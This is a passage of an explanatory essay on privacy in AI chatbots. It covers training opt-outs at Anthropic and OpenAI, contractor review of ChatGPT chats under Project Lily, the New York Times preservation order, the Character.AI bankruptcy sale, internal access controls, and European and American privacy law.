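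Anthropic presented the change as giving users a choice. Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded it as a move from opt-in to opt-out (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). Goldfarb's *Updates to Anthropic's Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), a law firm's client note, also describes training on users' chats as the new default. Users did have to answer, which is more than most companies ask, but the switch in the pop-up was already on, so anyone who pressed "Accept" without looking agreed to training. In a 2019 case about cookies, the European Union's highest court ruled that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent.

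The new terms covered only new or resumed chats, so a user who added one line to a two-year-old conversation brought it under those terms.

### What an opt-out leaves in place

Suppose the driver writes about his panic attacks on Monday and turns off training on Tuesday. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* promises only that new conversations will stay out of training. To withdraw Monday's chat, he would have to delete it, but deletion doesn't remove a copy that OpenAI has already de-identified and separated from his account.

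When a user turns training off, Anthropic leaves their old chats as well as new ones out of future training. Training runs already in progress will still use those chats, and models already trained on them will keep what they learned. Deleting a chat can't undo this, because training spreads its effects across the model's parameters.

OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* describes separate training controls for voice mode and for the files and other context that Codex works with. If someone isn't signed in, OpenAI saves their choice only in the browser they are using. OpenAI may also train on sessions in Daybreak, a programme that gives approved users more freedom in sensitive cybersecurity work, even if those users have opted out everywhere else. OpenAI says the purpose is to strengthen its defences against misuse.

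Rating a response can override a user's opt-out from training for that chat. If a driver who has opted out gives a breathing exercise a thumbs-up, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, including what he wrote about his licence. The company discloses this on a help page but not beside the button. A short notice there would be easy to add, though it would probably reduce the number of ratings.

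The driver also can't check whether a company honours his choice. Cornelißen makes this point in *Project Lily* (2026), a German trade article, and concludes that the only safe data is data that never reaches the provider. That is sound advice for passwords and customer records, but the driver can't get help with panic attacks without mentioning them.

### Project Lily

In September 2026, 404 Media reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations under the codename Project Lily. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) draws on leaked internal documents and real prompts. The contractors rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies, and what they read can include whole conversations.

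Part of the contractors' job is to make the chatbot less sycophantic and to stop it from presenting itself as human. This is a good reason to have people read chats, since a paid reviewer can mark down a flattering reply that the user loved. Invented conversations would be a poor substitute, because their writers may not think of the situations in which real users get flattered. The contractors were trying to reduce one of the harms described in earlier sections, but they were using the private chats of people who mostly didn't know this was happening.

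The contractors don't see usernames, but according to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, they can see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt. A reviewer may need this summary to judge whether the reply used the memories well. It sometimes shows where the person may live and what they have used ChatGPT for before, so a contractor who opens one chat can learn about others. With the driver's chat, a reviewer might see his town, his job and his two children's ages beside the panic attacks, which would be enough for a neighbour to recognise him.

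Before the chats reach reviewers, OpenAI runs them through a model called Privacy Filter that removes personal information. In a brochure, OpenAI (2025) said the filter had "state-of-the-art precision". Precision, in the technical sense, is the share of removed items that were personal. It doesn't measure how much the filter misses, which is what matters to the driver. On its page about the filter, OpenAI acknowledges that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has limited context.

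Even a good filter lets many private details through at this scale. Anthropic's audit of Clio found private information in about 10% of raw chats. If the same were true of ChatGPT and a filter fully cleaned 95% of the chats containing private information, contractors who read a million conversations would still see private information in about 5,000 of them.

OpenAI told 404 Media that it tries to remove personal information first, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. It didn't answer when asked where it tells users that people may read their chats, but pointed to a help page after publication. The next day, Cornelißen checked OpenAI's help article on training and its European privacy policy, and found no explicit statement in either that people read chats.

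OpenAI discloses on a help page that authorised staff and service providers may access chats from its consumer services for four reasons, one of which is to improve its models unless the user has opted out. The page also asks people not to enter sensitive information they wouldn't want reviewed. Users have to look for this page, though, and someone who works with the prompts told 404 Media that users wouldn't imagine "some contractor somewhere" analysing their conversations.

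Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models. Constantin reports that this applies to users who have the training setting on, and that Anthropic removes account identifiers first. Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* adds that only a small number of staff involved in training have access. But on another help page, Anthropic states that its employees can't access chats by default, and the only exceptions it lists are feedback the user chose to send and enforcement of its rules. A user who read only that page could reasonably conclude that nobody reads chats for training.

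Google tells Gemini users on screen that people review some saved chats. It keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. Meta also uses contractors to review chats, and in 2025 several of them told Business Insider that the chats often included names, phone numbers and other identifying details.

So human review is normal in the industry, and Project Lily was not a security failure. Cornelißen argues that it probably didn't include business chats, because OpenAI doesn't train on them by default, but 404 Media's report doesn't establish whether it did. OpenAI could largely fix the consent problem by adding a sentence to the training switch itself, such as "People may read your chats." Some users would then switch training off, and those with the most sensitive chats might be the most likely to. OpenAI would lose some of its best evidence about flattery,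 but the chats it still used would come from people who had knowingly agreed.

### The *New York Times* and 20 million chats

A company may have to hand over chats even if it keeps its promises. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that the companies had trained models on its articles without permission and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduced them. The *Times* and other publishers asked for users' conversations to find out how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles.

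In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted. Users who deleted a chat that June could no longer count on OpenAI to erase it within 30 days. The order didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu, or API customers with zero data retention. OpenAI noted on a help page that legal developments might affect how long it kept data. The company's duty to preserve new chats ended in September 2025.

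That November, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million de-identified chats. OpenAI had proposed a sample of this size instead of the 120 million chats the publishers wanted, but then asked to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. It argued that more than 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the case, which would leave fewer than 2,000 that did.

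The publishers replied that they needed the other chats too. Whether ChatGPT's use of journalism is lawful depends partly on how people ordinarily use ChatGPT, and a search for copied articles can't show that. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. He found that the removal of identifying details and a protective order, which limits who may see the chats and how they may use them, protected users enough. OpenAI had cited a case about secretly recorded phone calls, but he said that case was different because ChatGPT's users had given their messages to the company voluntarily.

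The last point is the weakest from the users' side. The driver sent OpenAI his message voluntarily, but to get advice, and he was never a party to the lawsuit. Purpose limitation protects him very little because courts can override it. OpenAI's privacy policy allows it to keep data for as long as a legal obligation lasts.

Only chats that a company no longer has are safe from such an order, which is a strong argument for short retention. But Anthropic gives safety as a reason to store chats with its strongest models. A fixed limit such as 30 days is a reasonable compromise, though a preservation order can suspend it.

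### The sale of Character.AI

When a company fails, its users' chats may be among its most valuable remaining assets. Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, announced in October 2026 that it was bankrupt. Investors had once valued the company at over $1 billion, but lawsuits over the deaths of young users had damaged it, Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). Attorneys general from 42 states objected to a sale of its users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

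The platform went to auction anyway, with a winning bid of over $32 million, subject to the court's approval, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the company's statement from early December. The service is to continue under the buyer, who will receive the user data, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

One argument for transferring the chats with the service is that a companion without its record of past conversations is hardly the same product, and some users would be distressed by the loss. A buyer that runs the same service under the same rules would also be using the chats for the purpose people wrote them for. The argument is much weaker if the buyer mainly wants romantic and confessional chats as training data, or as a guide to what keeps lonely people talking. Excluding minors protects the group at greatest risk,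 but only if Character.AI knows which users are minors.

American bankruptcy law may protect users less than they expect. If a company's privacy policy prohibited it from transferring personal information, the court must consider that promise, with advice from an independent privacy ombudsman, before approving a sale that would break it. A company can avoid this step by writing a policy that permits transfers. OpenAI's policy permits them, and also lets the company disclose personal data to other parties while they are still examining a possible deal, so a losing bidder could have seen some of it.

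A court could strengthen consent in a sale by requiring the buyer to ask each user for permission before using old chats, and to delete the chats of those who don't reply. This would lower the sale price, and creditors would bear the loss.

### Controls on who sees what

A company can do much to limit who reads the driver's chat. Companies have documented some of these controls in enough detail for an outsider to examine or partly check them, but have only promised others.

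The most basic control is least access, which means people can open only what their work requires. OpenAI says it limits access to authorised people on a need-to-know basis, and Anthropic states a similar rule. Neither tells consumer users how many people qualify, though Project Lily alone involves hundreds.

Misuse is easier to catch when a company logs each time staff view users' chats and requires them to give a reason. OpenAI says it monitors and logs all access to users' content. For models with a required 30-day storage period, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* limits reviews to a small set of approved people and describes a log they can't alter or suppress.

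Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes the best-documented control, which the company offers to some business customers. When an employee views a customer's message, Anthropic's software records the message's identifier, the time, the employee's department and a reason. The reason must be either a safety review or the investigation of an incident affecting the customer. The customer receives the record within two business days and can match the identifier against its own records to see which message the employee read. The customer also gets a record if Anthropic keeps a message beyond the normal period.

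The customer still has to trust that Anthropic's software records every view. Some customers hold their own encryption keys, and a separate log shows when Anthropic uses them. But Anthropic's systems keep a key for a short time after fetching it, so a view may leave no entry in the key log. The records also don't name the employee who viewed the data or restrict what employees may read.

Access Transparency is not available for Claude's consumer plans or Claude for Work, so the people with the most personal chats get the least information about who has read them. Extending it to consumers would be harder, because a notice could warn a scammer that investigators were reviewing the account. Anthropic could delay notices in those cases and still tell the driver, some weeks later, that a person had read his chat to improve the model.

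| Control | Documented | Only promised, or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Least access | General rules at OpenAI and Anthropic | Numbers of people with access |
| Logged, justified viewing | Detailed records for some Anthropic API customers | Logs of access to consumer chats, which users can't see |
| Separate safety and growth teams | A restricted version of Clio for Anthropic's safety team | Any published rule that keeps safety findings from growth teams |
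| Review before a finding is reused | Anthropic's checks before outside researchers published their results | Any published check on reuse inside the company |
| Outside audit | A privacy test of one Anthropic pilot by Imperial College London; security audits | A published audit of who reads consumer chats and why |

The security audits in the last row mostly examine whether a company follows its own security procedures. They are useful against careless staff and hackers, but a company can pass one while its growth team studies lonely users, if its procedures allow that. An audit designed for chat logs would take a random sample of the times staff viewed chats, check the reason recorded for each, and look for viewings that left no record. It would also trace a sample of findings to see which teams received them.

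### Whether growth teams should see safety findings

Some findings identify nobody but are still dangerous because of what a company could do with them. Suppose safety researchers find that people who mention panic attacks late at night tend to keep chatting until three in the morning. A product team could use this to have the chatbot suggest going to bed, but a growth team, whose job is to increase use, could send those people a notification at 11 p.m. to get them to start chatting.

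One proposal is to keep safety findings away from growth teams altogether, which has the advantage of not depending on anyone's good intentions. An employee with a target for daily users may sincerely believe that sending users a late-night message is kind, and is more likely to believe it if the message raises the number of daily users.

One objection to a strict barrier is that the people who build the product have to know what is wrong with it. After the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI found that the memory feature made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence that this happened generally. That finding is of little use unless it reaches the team that builds memory. A strict barrier could also give managers an excuse, because a growth team that never sees evidence of harm can truthfully say it didn't know.

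A barrier would also be only partly effective, because withholding the researchers' explanation would slow a growth team down but not stop it. The team can see from engagement data alone that some people chat until three in the morning, and it can use an A/B test to find a message that keeps them awake without anyone knowing why it works.

The reply is convincing for product teams in general, but it doesn't show that a growth team needs every detail. To stop notifications from harming people, the team needs to know not to send them late at night, but it doesn't need a list of the users most likely to respond or a ranking of the worries that keep people typing. Safety staff could give growth teams limits and pass-or-fail tests, and share the full findings with the people who have to change the model or the memory feature.

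The company would then need a review for cases in between. A team requesting a finding would state what it planned to change and how it would measure success. A reviewer whose pay didn't depend on growth would approve a goal such as fewer distressed users chatting after midnight, but reject one such as more evening sessions among anxious users. An auditor could later compare the request with what the team had built. The review would add days to some projects, which is a small delay for findings about people in distress.

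### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, requires a company to collect data for specified purposes and not to reuse it in ways incompatible with them. To judge compatibility, the company must consider the link between the old and new purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect the person, and safeguards such as encryption. Using the driver's chat to fix a fault in the replies would probably be compatible, but using it to advertise sedatives to him very probably would not.

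Consent is only one of several legal grounds for using data. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) bases training on "legitimate interests" instead, which means OpenAI doesn't have to ask first but must let users object. European regulators accepted in December 2024 that this ground can support training AI models. The company must have a lawful interest, need the data, and show that people's rights don't outweigh its interest. That balance depends partly on what users can reasonably expect, so Project Lily could weaken OpenAI's case if few users expected contractors to read their chats.

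The driver's message raises a further difficulty because it concerns his health. The GDPR forbids using health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Legitimate interests is not one of the exceptions. A company that trains on millions of chats can try to filter out such messages, but it will miss some.

EU law also requires organisations to tell people who will receive their data. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which an EU banking authority had passed people's comments to the consultancy Deloitte under codes instead of names. The court held that the duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects the data, and depends on whether that organisation itself can identify them. Constantin applies this to Project Lily and argues that OpenAI had to tell users at the start who would receive their data, because OpenAI can tell who wrote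 a prompt even if a contractor can't.

The ruling doesn't settle how clearly OpenAI had to tell users that people read their conversations. OpenAI's European policy mentions vendors and service providers, and Cornelißen notes that data protection authorities must decide whether that covers hundreds of people reading conversations. Italy's authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, including €9 million for using data without an adequate legal basis, and OpenAI said it would appeal.

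### What American regulators require

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act when a company deceives consumers or treats them unfairly, so much depends on what the company promised. In 2024, the FTC warned that a company may break the law if it quietly rewrites its terms to allow AI training on data it already holds. Anthropic's 2025 change raised less of this concern because the company notified users and excluded old chats from training unless users resumed them.

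The closest precedent for Project Lily is the FTC's 2023 case against Ring, Amazon's home camera company. The FTC accused Ring of letting employees and contractors watch customers' private videos and of using videos to train algorithms without consent. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and to delete certain videos and the algorithms it had derived from them. The case shows that American regulators can treat loose internal access as a violation in itself, and that they can target what a company has built from the data as well as the data. However, Ring's access was much less controlled than what OpenAI describes, and some Ring staff had spied on customers.

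Courts may soon have to decide how far this reasoning applies to chatbots. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI had misled them about privacy, because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of chats, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Another proposed class action, filed in October, accuses OpenAI of training on the chats of millions of young users without valid consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs*. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same week, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that many of their claims resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta.

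Some states go further than federal law. California requires companies to limit their use of personal information to what is reasonably necessary for the purpose they disclosed, or for another purpose compatible with the context in which they collected it. This is close to the European principle.

### The gap for aggregate findings

All of these rules protect information about identifiable people. A finding such as "users who mention panic attacks stay longer if the chatbot ends each reply with a question" doesn't identify anyone, so the GDPR doesn't apply to it. The driver can't ask to see that finding, object to it or have it deleted, even though his chat helped produce it. California's privacy law also excludes aggregate information.

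Producing the finding does fall under the GDPR, because it involves processing the driver's chat. But the GDPR treats statistical work as compatible with the purpose for which the data was collected, provided the company has suitable safeguards. OpenAI's European and American policies both allow it to use aggregated data to improve its services and to share that data with others.

European law applies again if the company uses the finding on a particular person. A system that identifies the driver as an anxious user and sends him a notification at 11 p.m. is using his personal data, so he can object. But a company can avoid this by training the chatbot to end every reply to every user with a question. It then doesn't need to know who is anxious, and the change will still have the most effect on the people the finding was about. Better anonymisation wouldn't help, because a finding protected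 by differential privacy can be just as useful for keeping the driver awake.

Other laws may apply to how the product affects users. The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation that causes significant harm, and consumer law covers unfair practices. But enforcing these laws requires evidence of those effects, which is usually inside the company. A narrow rule would help. It could require large developers to record each finding about what makes vulnerable users stay, spend or change their minds, which teams received it, and what they did with it. A regulator investigating a chatbot that keeps people awake could then ask for the record without reading anyone's chats.
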